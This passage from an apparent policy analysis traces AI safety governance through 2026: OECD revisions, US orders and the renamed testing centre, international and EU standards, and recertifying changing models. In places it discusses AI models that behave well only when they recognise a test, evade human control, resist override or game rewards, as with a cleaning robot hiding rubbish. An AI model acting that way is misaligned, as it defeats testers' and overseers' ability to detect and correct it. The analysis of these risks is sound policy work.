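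The tests were still a poor match for AI safety in the 2016 sense of preventing accidents, because those for biology, hacking and safeguards mainly concern what a malicious person could do with a model. The order's third example, the evasion of human control, is nearer to the 2016 meaning, but the institute published no results on it. It is also by far the hardest of the three to test. A model trying to pass would hide its knowledge of chemistry only if it recognised the test, but a model that deceives its overseers will, by definition, try to deceive the testers too.

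### The OECD text after 2019

The OECD revised its Recommendation twice in the same period. Its Council changed the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, a week after Bletchley, but the responsible committee had already approved the draft on 16 October, so the summit did not prompt it. A broader revision followed on 3 May 2024, after a five-year review. These are the changes that matter most for safety:

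| Subject | 2019 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives of an AI system | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What systems should not pose | unreasonable safety risk | unreasonable safety or security risks |
| Undesired behaviour | no provision | people can override, repair or decommission the system |
| Integrity of information | no provision | part of the safety principle |
| Traceability and risk management | part of the safety principle | part of the accountability principle |
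| Risks to manage | privacy, digital security, safety, bias | bias, safety, security, privacy, labour rights, intellectual property |

The OECD's new definition allows for implicit objectives, whereas the old one assumed that people define every objective. Nobody tells the cleaning robot to hide rubbish under the rug, for example, but a reward for seeing no mess implies it. However, the definition only determines which machines the principles apply to, and the robot was already an AI system under the old wording. The principles don't call for anyone to identify a system's implicit objectives or compare them with what its owner wanted.

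The United States adheres to the revised Recommendation, but its statutory definition of AI still includes the phrase "human-defined objectives". Biden's order also used that definition, a few lines above its passage on models that evade human control.

The provision on undesired behaviour fixes more. A robot that hides rubbish does no harm, so it poses no "unreasonable safety risk", but its behaviour is plainly undesired, and the company should now have a way to stop it. An auditor can quite easily press the stop button and see whether the robot stops, which is a better test of safety than checking that a risk register exists.

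However, the provision applies only "as appropriate", and it helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, though the text doesn't call for anyone to look for problems. It also assumes that the system will let people intervene, but a system that treats a wrong goal as certain may have no reason to do so. And once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't switch off other people's copies.

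The OECD briefly explained why it moved risk management from the safety principle to accountability, calling accountability "the most appropriate principle" for it. The move is defensible because companies should manage risks to privacy and fairness as well as safety, and it was a little strange to file all of that work under safety. The current text also expects companies to cooperate with suppliers and users, who may know about risks that the developer cannot see. But the move took the most auditable duties out of the safety principle. The OECD replaced them with the override, which is a gain, and a clause on the integrity of information, which concerns misinformation and has little to do with accidents. Safety was also one of four named risks in 2019 and is now one of six, and the OECD classes it as a human right, along with security and privacy.

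The 2024 text therefore gives people a way to respond when a machine does the wrong thing, but does not require anyone to search for the fault. The recommendations to governments changed even less. They do not mention safety institutes, although Britain and the United States already had them. The next report on how countries are carrying out the Recommendation is due by 2029.

### Revocation and renaming

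President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (law firm Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*). He later described the revocation as ending his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The revocation ended the duty to report test results but left the AI RMF in place, because Congress had required the framework by statute and a president cannot revoke a statute. The institute had no such protection, since the executive branch had created it and could change it at will. Safety therefore had stronger legal protection as one item on the framework's list than as the work of a separate institute.

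In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". The new name fairly reflects the administration's attitude, but the centre's work changed less than the name suggests. The department kept the centre inside NIST and told it to keep making voluntary agreements with companies and testing their models for national security risks. It wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to study foreign AI systems.

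Most of these subjects were already in the institute's programme. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an anonymous blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). If that is right, the centre, whose name does not include "safety", can test models from more companies than the institute could.

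The word "demonstrable" may have changed the work more than the new name did. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds a software flaw, but if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tester can't demonstrate any misbehaviour until the model is in use. An official who follows the instruction strictly would therefore give the lowest priority to the risk that models evade human control.

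Britain and Germany, like the United States, moved from "safety" to "security". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute with the same name, according to the think tank LawAI, to honour a commitment made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The commitment was to support AI "Safety and Security Institutes", but the German name mentions only security. Trump's dislike of Biden's policies cannot explain the British and German choices. A more likely reason is that governments already have ministries and budgets for security, and enemies to defend against, but no equivalents for accidents.

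The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST shortened it to the NIST AI Consortium. In this case, the work seems to have changed too. The consortium's aims now include innovation, adoption and promoting the use of American AI, none of which is a safety task. NIST promised in the announcement to continue "some" of the previous work, and in its *AI Consortium FAQs* in July to continue "much" of it.

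The consortium had more than 280 member organisations, but FedScoop found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to say how much was lost. Its activities had presumably slowed or stopped, since NIST expected them to "resume in earnest" in August 2026.

The consortium now has six task groups. Five of them cover:

- draft standards for testing AI
- tools for assessing risks and impacts
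- gaps in the science of evaluation
- templates for documenting data, models and tests
- the faults of language models that intelligence analysts might use, such as false reasoning and leaks of sensitive information

The sixth group, on chemical and biological security, was part of the earlier consortium, and NIST is restarting it. It most clearly continues the work on dangerous capabilities. The group on testing has the broadest task: to help people determine whether a system "meets its design requirements" and is good enough for its intended use. This is the old idea of validation, and it still leaves a gap if the requirements are wrong. None of the six descriptions mentions systems that pursue the wrong goal or escape oversight.

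Under the new agreement, members may describe the consortium in public only in a statement that NIST has written, and must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance, so outsiders are unlikely to learn much more from them. The approved statement gives the consortium's aim as "innovative and secure development and use of AI", which keeps only "secure" from Biden's three adjectives, safe, secure and trustworthy.

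### What NIST means by "super intelligence"

NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May, and by October 2026 it had changed the consortium's web page again. It now invites organisations to help "promote the development of super intelligence (SI)". It asks for experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities", and describes some of the consortium's focus areas as supporting the adoption of "super intelligence technologies". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human abilities. Taken literally, the page means that NIST is asking for help to build the technology that many safety researchers fear most.

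The page does not define the term, but a presidential order does. On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition, which refers to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes that legal definitions have not changed for now.

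On NIST's pages, "super intelligence technologies" therefore means what "AI technologies" meant in May, so it includes the office-cleaning robot and even a spam filter. NIST seems to have replaced the term by hand and missed a few places, since the page still has "NIST AI Consortium" in its title and NIST still asks applicants on the form what "AI expertise" they offer. Other agencies are just as inconsistent. Giella found that the State Department describes its programme on AI supply chains as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then writes "AI" four times further down the same page.

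The new name doesn't change the work, but it could still cause problems for safety. Officials no longer have the usual word for systems that actually exceed human abilities. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to keep "artificial intelligence" as the general term and reserve "SI" for models that are close to that level or have reached it. If he is right, "SI" will mean different things in Congress and in the agencies.

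### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought the government back into testing on a larger scale. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer networks, but one section deals with new AI models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark for how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA designates a model a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version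 of AI executive order* (2026).

The three presidential orders that mark the main turns in American policy compare as follows:

| | February 2019 | October 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities wanted in AI | reliable, robust, trustworthy | safe, secure, trustworthy | secure |
| Dangerous capabilities named | none | help with weapons, hacking, evading human control | hacking |
| NIST's task | write a plan for standards | write guidelines, start on benchmarks | advise other agencies |
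| New duties for AI developers | none | report on the largest models | none |

Neither "safety" nor "trustworthy" appears in the 2026 order. The nearest word is "trusted", which describes the organisations that get early access to a model, not the model. As it had in 2019, the White House used looser language in its publicity than in the order. The order's phrase about deploying the "best and most secure technology" became "best and safest tech" in the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

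The early access is meant for defence. The government and the developer choose partners who can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure, and elsewhere in the order Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such tools. A bank that searches its own software with the new model may find security holes before criminals do. This makes the bank safer but not the model, and it belongs to what Hendrycks and colleagues call systemic safety. It is a sensible measure, and the attribute lists had nothing like it because they describe the qualities of an AI system, not how well prepared everyone else is.

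The benchmark measures only what a model can do. The NSA would therefore designate an excellent hacker that refuses every improper request, but not a mediocre one that lies to its users and resists correction. It is reasonable to sort models by ability first, because a deceptive system with few abilities can do little damage. The benchmark may also catch most of the models that matter, since a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking will probably be good at much else. The approach is weaker after designation, because the order does not require a test of whether a designated model would break into a computer without being asked.

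The framework came "weeks after rogue agents breached companies", according to the summary of *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the order's section on crime, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, which does not help much when an agent hacks without being told to.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework almost on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, and CBS News found that the White House had still not released it by 10 September.

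Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages that month, nearly all of them blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed little except that two officials had taken part in the discussions, one of whom was Kratsios, who now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over the key documents in early November, despite its September agreement with the group.

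Even basic facts about the framework are missing. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain's institute, which has tested American models before their release.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order rules out any reading that would create a licence or a permit, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The NSA can sort models using a score and a cut-off, without the language of trustworthiness. NIST's seven characteristics never allowed models to be sorted this way. However, outsiders cannot check whether the score measures the right thing or whether officials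 apply the cut-off evenly.

The public cannot tell whether the framework lists safety, transparency and the other characteristics, but the available evidence suggests that it does not use them for anything important. The order that created it requires only a measure of hacking ability. The agencies in charge work on finance, intelligence and network defence, and NIST, which wrote the list of characteristics, has only an advisory role. A developer could complete every step of the AI RMF without knowing whether the NSA would designate its model.

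## What trustworthiness standards have done for safety by 2026

Defenders of the language of trustworthiness argue that it let officials and auditors turn safety into tasks, tests and records. The standards written since 2019 are the obvious place to check this claim. A standard can help show that a company has a process for managing risk, that an AI system passed a test, or that people came to less harm. As of December 2026, standards bodies have done a lot to show that companies have these processes, but much less to test the systems themselves. A fall in harm is very hard to measure, and in Europe it is too early to try.

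### Cihon's case for standards

In April 2019, after the American order and before the OECD principles, Cihon argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that existing standards bodies could spread safe practices between countries and companies without a new treaty or agency. He was working with the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which drew on his report in its comments to NIST.

Cihon sorted standards by what they cover and by whether firms want to follow them:

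| | Covers a product | Covers a management process |
|---|---|---|
| Firms gain by following it | Wi-Fi protocols | quality management (ISO 9001) |
| Firms may gain by ignoring it, so someone must enforce it | European safety marking | environmental management (ISO 14001), safety of road vehicles' electronics (ISO 26262) |

Safety standards mostly belong in the bottom row. A company that makes cleaning robots will follow the Wi-Fi standard without any pressure, because otherwise its robots cannot connect, but it saves money by skipping a collision test.

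Cihon thought outside pressure could still make firms comply. He listed laws, contracts, the fear of lawsuits, cheaper insurance and the influence of large markets. If one big market requires a standard, a multinational may follow it everywhere to simplify its paperwork, and then lobby other governments to impose it on its rivals. DuPont did this with ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

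The trade rules that favour international standards have limited force. Cihon noted that in 2015 governments notified the World Trade Organization of some 25,000 regulatory measures but raised only 473 concerns and brought six disputes. The rules also cover only products and the processes tied to them, so they could not spread a standard for AI research.

Cihon's best evidence came from management standards. By 2017, organisations held nearly 40,000 certificates for the main information security standard, in 159 countries, and more than 360,000 for ISO 14001, in 171 countries. Firms were willing to pay for ISO 14001 certification, which could cost over $100,000 per facility. But he conceded that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

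For AI, he proposed starting with a checklist for researchers, which the Center and its partners later recommended to NIST. Later standards could define high-risk projects, set the best practice for each level of risk, and add certification and monitoring, perhaps by tracking researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware. Developers of AI software could build the checklist into their programs so that nobody could train a model without completing it. An engineer planning to reward a robot for seeing no mess would then have to write down what "clean" means while the reward is still easy to change.

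Cihon did not expect this to happen by itself, since customers rarely ask for standards on research. He also found that few of the leading AI organisations were on the committees. Of these, only Google and Microsoft belonged to the American group that feeds into SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards.

### What the international standards require

SC 42's overview of trustworthiness, still a draft in 2019, came out in 2020 as ISO/IEC TR 24028. It and the committee's most relevant later documents ask for rather different things:

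| Document | What it is | What it requires for safety |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | an overview of trustworthiness | nothing; it surveys threats and ways to reduce them |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | guidance on managing AI risk | nothing; it suggests how to adapt ordinary risk management to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | requirements for an AI management system | assess and treat AI risks, and assess effects on people and society |
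| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | a report on functional safety and AI | nothing; it describes ways to use AI in or alongside safety functions |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. The certificate covers how the organisation works. An annex lists safety, fairness and privacy among the objectives an organisation might adopt, and the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which leaves the same gap as NIST's 2019 plan.

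Functional safety is the older tradition that comes closest to setting a numerical limit. Engineers list what could go wrong, rate how likely and how serious each hazard is, decide how reliable the protection must be, and show that it is that reliable. Industries derive their own versions of the general standard, IEC 61508, for cars, nuclear plants and so on. An employee of a company developing self-driving technology told Cihon that every team there cited the standard in its safety strategy.

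AI is a bad fit for this tradition, partly because of design and partly because testing would take too long. For equipment in continuous use, the third of the four levels in IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the statistical rule from the hospital example, a company that relied on testing alone would need about three times that, or 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. That would take one robot about 3,400 years of continuous operation, or a thousand robots over three years, and the company would have to start again if it changed the software significantly.

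For ordinary software, engineers get around this by also examining the design, for instance by checking each part of the program against the specification. They cannot check a neural network this way. The usual alternative, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers, is to let the AI control the machine but have a simpler system prevent accidents. A sensor that cuts a cleaning robot's motor whenever a person comes within half a metre will protect people's feet however strange the robot's goal is, but it will not stop the robot from hiding rubbish under the rug. Software agents have no obvious equivalent of the half-metre rule, because their harmful actions may look just like their useful ones.

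*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeats Cihon's complaint that international committees had concentrated on market efficiency and ethics, but it cites his 2019 report for this, so it is not independent evidence that nothing had changed. It also says that people who call for standards on the most advanced AI often don't make clear what kind they mean. This is an obstacle because a committee needs to know whether it is writing a definition, a test or a procedure.

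### The American framework since 2023

Nobody knows exactly how widely organisations use NIST's AI RMF. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page gives examples of organisations that use it or build on it, but these don't show what share of organisations do so. The framework has no certification system, so there are no certificates to count, unlike with ISO 14001.

Some state legislators have given NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) legal weight. Colorado's AI law, as passed in May 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Texas passed a law in 2025 with a similar defence, based on NIST's July 2024 generative AI supplement. Barrett and colleagues had expected roughly this use of the framework as evidence of due care. But Colorado's law was about discrimination in decisions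 such as hiring and lending, so it mainly rewarded companies for managing bias.

Both laws refer to the latest version of NIST's framework, so its revision matters outside Washington. According to NIST, the White House used its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. More than a year later, NIST still described the new version as in progress.

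None of these deletions concerns accidents, and NIST could make all of them without changing its definition of "safe" or the requirement to demonstrate safety before deployment. The deletions are more likely to affect how the framework treats fairness. Still, putting safety in a broad list has a drawback. Officials reopened the whole framework because of a political dispute over other items, so a company that wants to base its safety work on it does not yet know exactly what the next version will contain.

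NIST's more recent work is more specific. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile, or supplement, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and transport. The aim is to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need. The examples in ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, include:

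- robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers"
- monitoring systems that resist doctored inputs
- systems that predict whether equipment will stay stable, with performance guarantees that someone can verify
- optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions and alert a human supervisor

These are much closer to engineering requirements than the seven characteristics are. A water company could ask a supplier to show what happens to the chlorine pumps when the AI fails, and could check by switching the AI off. In the examples, safety is also something to build around the AI, much as it is in functional safety. But the profile is at an early stage, and like the rest of the framework, it will be voluntary guidance for operators.

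In July, NIST also announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Using unpublished data helps because a model can do well on a public test simply by having seen the answers in training. It helps less when a model recognises a test from its style and behaves better for that reason. A high grade is also evidence of safety only if the graded task is relevant to safety. CAISI's tests of dangerous capabilities have a clearer link to harm.

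### Presumption of conformity in Europe

The European Union has gone much further than the United States in tying standards to law. Its AI Act, published in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A harmonised standard translates these requirements into technical detail, in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks a recognised standards body for a standard on particular articles of the law.
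2. A committee of the body drafts it, and national members comment on it.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities. If an inspector doubts that the supplier of a hospital's triage model has proper quality controls, and there is no standard, the supplier has to argue that its controls satisfy the law. If the supplier has followed a cited standard, the inspector has to show that they don't. Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption to the requirements that a standard covers (European Union, 2024). A provider may ignore the standards and rely on its own reading of the law, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard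 Setting* points out, but it then gets no presumption.

This is about as easy to administer as a legal duty can be, provided that the standards exist. The Commission asked for them in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Safety is not a separate area because the Act treats health, safety and fundamental rights as what the requirements protect, whereas NIST's framework lists safety alongside transparency and privacy. The European arrangement is better for safety in one respect, since a company has less excuse to treat good documentation as making up for a dangerous system.

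One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament researchers keep up to date. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, approved the standard in June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October, about 41 months after the Commission's first request.

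Consumer representatives helped to write EN 18286, a quality management standard that gives companies a concrete framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", and *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, also from CEN-CENELEC, describes it as turning legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. But it applies to the company that makes the AI, and the standards on accuracy and robustness, which should cover the AI itself more directly, are unfinished. It is not surprising that the quality management standard came first, since committees have written such standards for decades, while NIST thought in 2019 that measuring AI safety still needed basic research.

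Cihon's hope that international standards would carry over into national law has had a setback in the EU. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The British standards body BSI similarly found, in its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001 matches the legal duties as written. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

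### Late standards, later duties

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. That October they decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a standard if the round of national comments was positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The bodies called this exceptional and temporary. A standard with a known weakness could therefore give companies a presumption of conformity until the next version is ready, unless the Commission refuses to cite it.

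The European Union then postponed the high-risk duties through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July. Duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In the preamble, legislators cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among their reasons.

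Standards were supposed to make these duties easier to apply, but the lack of them helped delay the duties by a year or more. Legislators had a decent case for the delay, because inspectors without standards or working authorities would have struggled to enforce the rules consistently. But any law that waits for standards gives companies a reason to welcome delays in writing them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also criticised the postponement. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time.

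Who writes the standards is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. The European Commission replied that it must monitor the process closely and that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. It can decline to cite a bad standard, but it considers the technical content the standards bodies' responsibility as long as the result meets the law. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

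This matters for safety because choices that look technical can involve a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. For example, a standard that lets a company report one error rate for all patients would hide the triage model's failures with patients on beta blockers. An outsider would want to know whether the person who proposed that wording worked for a hospital or for a company that sells triage models.

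### A separate chapter for safety and security

The EU took a different approach to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for them, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and lists the risks that developers have to consider, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. NIST's 72 subcategories contain no such list. Because the chapters are separate, Elon Musk's company xAI was able to sign only the safety and security chapter.

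The chapter is in many ways what Cihon had proposed, with its written safety framework, model evaluations and reporting of serious incidents. However, it came from a law and a Commission process rather than from standards committees. That fits his prediction that the market was unlikely to produce a safety standard for research.

Much of the chapter still concerns organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who answers for risk inside a company. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote "a healthy risk culture". An auditor can check the names and budgets more easily than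 the culture, which may matter more when a developer has a model ready and a competitor has just released one.

| | Harmonised standards | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | high-risk systems with a known use | the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Written by | standards committees | independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Specific dangers named | depends on the standard | weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
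| Presumption of conformity | yes, once cited | no |
| Status in late 2026 | one cited, the rest in development | in use since 2025 |

The code gives developers weaker legal protection than harmonised standards would, but it arrived sooner and addresses danger more directly. Like the AI RMF, it has the weakness that developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though the code requires them to justify those criteria to a regulator. The Parliament's researchers reported in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so the stronger protection is not available to developers.

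### Processes, tests and harm

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or conformity with EN 18286 is evidence that a process exists, and NIST's new platform can show how a model performed on a test. An organisation that follows the AI RMF properly should have both a process and test results, but it may have chosen the tests and the pass mark itself. Neither a process nor a test result is evidence that fewer people were hurt.

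A process can still be worth having, as with the hospital's file on its triage model, but showing that it improves outcomes requires separate evidence. Neither NIST nor CEN-CENELEC gives any figure for accidents avoided when it presents its documents. Such a figure could hardly exist yet for EN 18286, because the standard is a few months old and the duties it supports start in December 2027.

The measurement is possible in principle for ordinary accidents. Suppose triage models make one serious error for every 10,000 patients, and that a standard would cut this by a fifth. A researcher compares equal numbers of patients at hospitals that follow the standard and hospitals that don't. If the second group has m errors, the first should have about 0.8m. The expected difference is 0.2m, and its standard deviation is √(1.8m). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of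 significance, the researcher needs

0.2m ≥ 2.8 × √(1.8m), or m ≥ 353 approximately

That means about 3.5 million patients in each group. At 40,000 emergency patients a year, the study needs 88 hospitals that follow the standard and 88 that don't, all reporting errors in the same way for a year. Even then, careful hospitals may be more likely to adopt the standard, so a lower error rate could reflect their existing care rather than the standard. Introducing the standard in phases, to hospitals in random order, would largely solve this problem.

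The method doesn't work for rare disasters because it would require waiting for 353 of them. Regulators have to rely instead on tests, near misses and arguments about how a system works. Serious incident reports under the European code may eventually provide some of the data, if companies report honestly and use the same definitions.

### Certifying systems that keep changing

A certificate for a management process can remain valid through many changes to the AI because it contains so little information about any particular version. A test result is more informative but applies only to the version tested. Companies frequently retrain and adjust their models, so neither kind of evidence is enough by itself.

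The AI Act deals with part of this problem. A provider has to assess a high-risk system before selling it, monitor it afterwards, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), this is either a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Many updates don't meet this definition but still change how people should use the system.

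Suppose the hospital allows the triage model to wrongly rank up to 1% of any patient group as non-urgent. The first version misranks 0.2% of the 2,000 patients on beta blockers seen each year, or four patients. An update improves the model for everyone else but raises this figure to 0.8%, or sixteen patients. Both versions are within the limit, so the provider may not need a new assessment. But after months of use, the nurses have learned that they can rely on the model for these patients, and nobody has told them that it is now wrong four times as often.

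Ferrario and Hatherley propose a second, lower threshold for changes that matter to users but do not break the limit. Crossing it triggers a notice to the people affected, while breaking the limit triggers action by the provider or regulator. They do not want companies to announce every update, because busy staff would stop reading the notices. In this case, a rule that staff must be told about any rise of more than 0.3 percentage points would have warned the nurses. Someone still has to choose the thresholds and the patient groups to track, and a harmful change in an untracked group will go unnoticed.

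American medical device regulators use a related idea, which Ferrario and Hatherley also describe. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make to its AI and how it will test them. This suits a triage model, whose maker can predict that it will need retraining on new patients. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because developers are often surprised by what a new version can do.

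NIST has also moved towards continuous checking, at least for security. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof about AI that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics. NIST (2026) presents the proof as support for a security model in which people continuously monitor and update AI systems. But more frequent checks would help with the hospital's bed-management agent only if the hospital also kept a record the agent could not edit.
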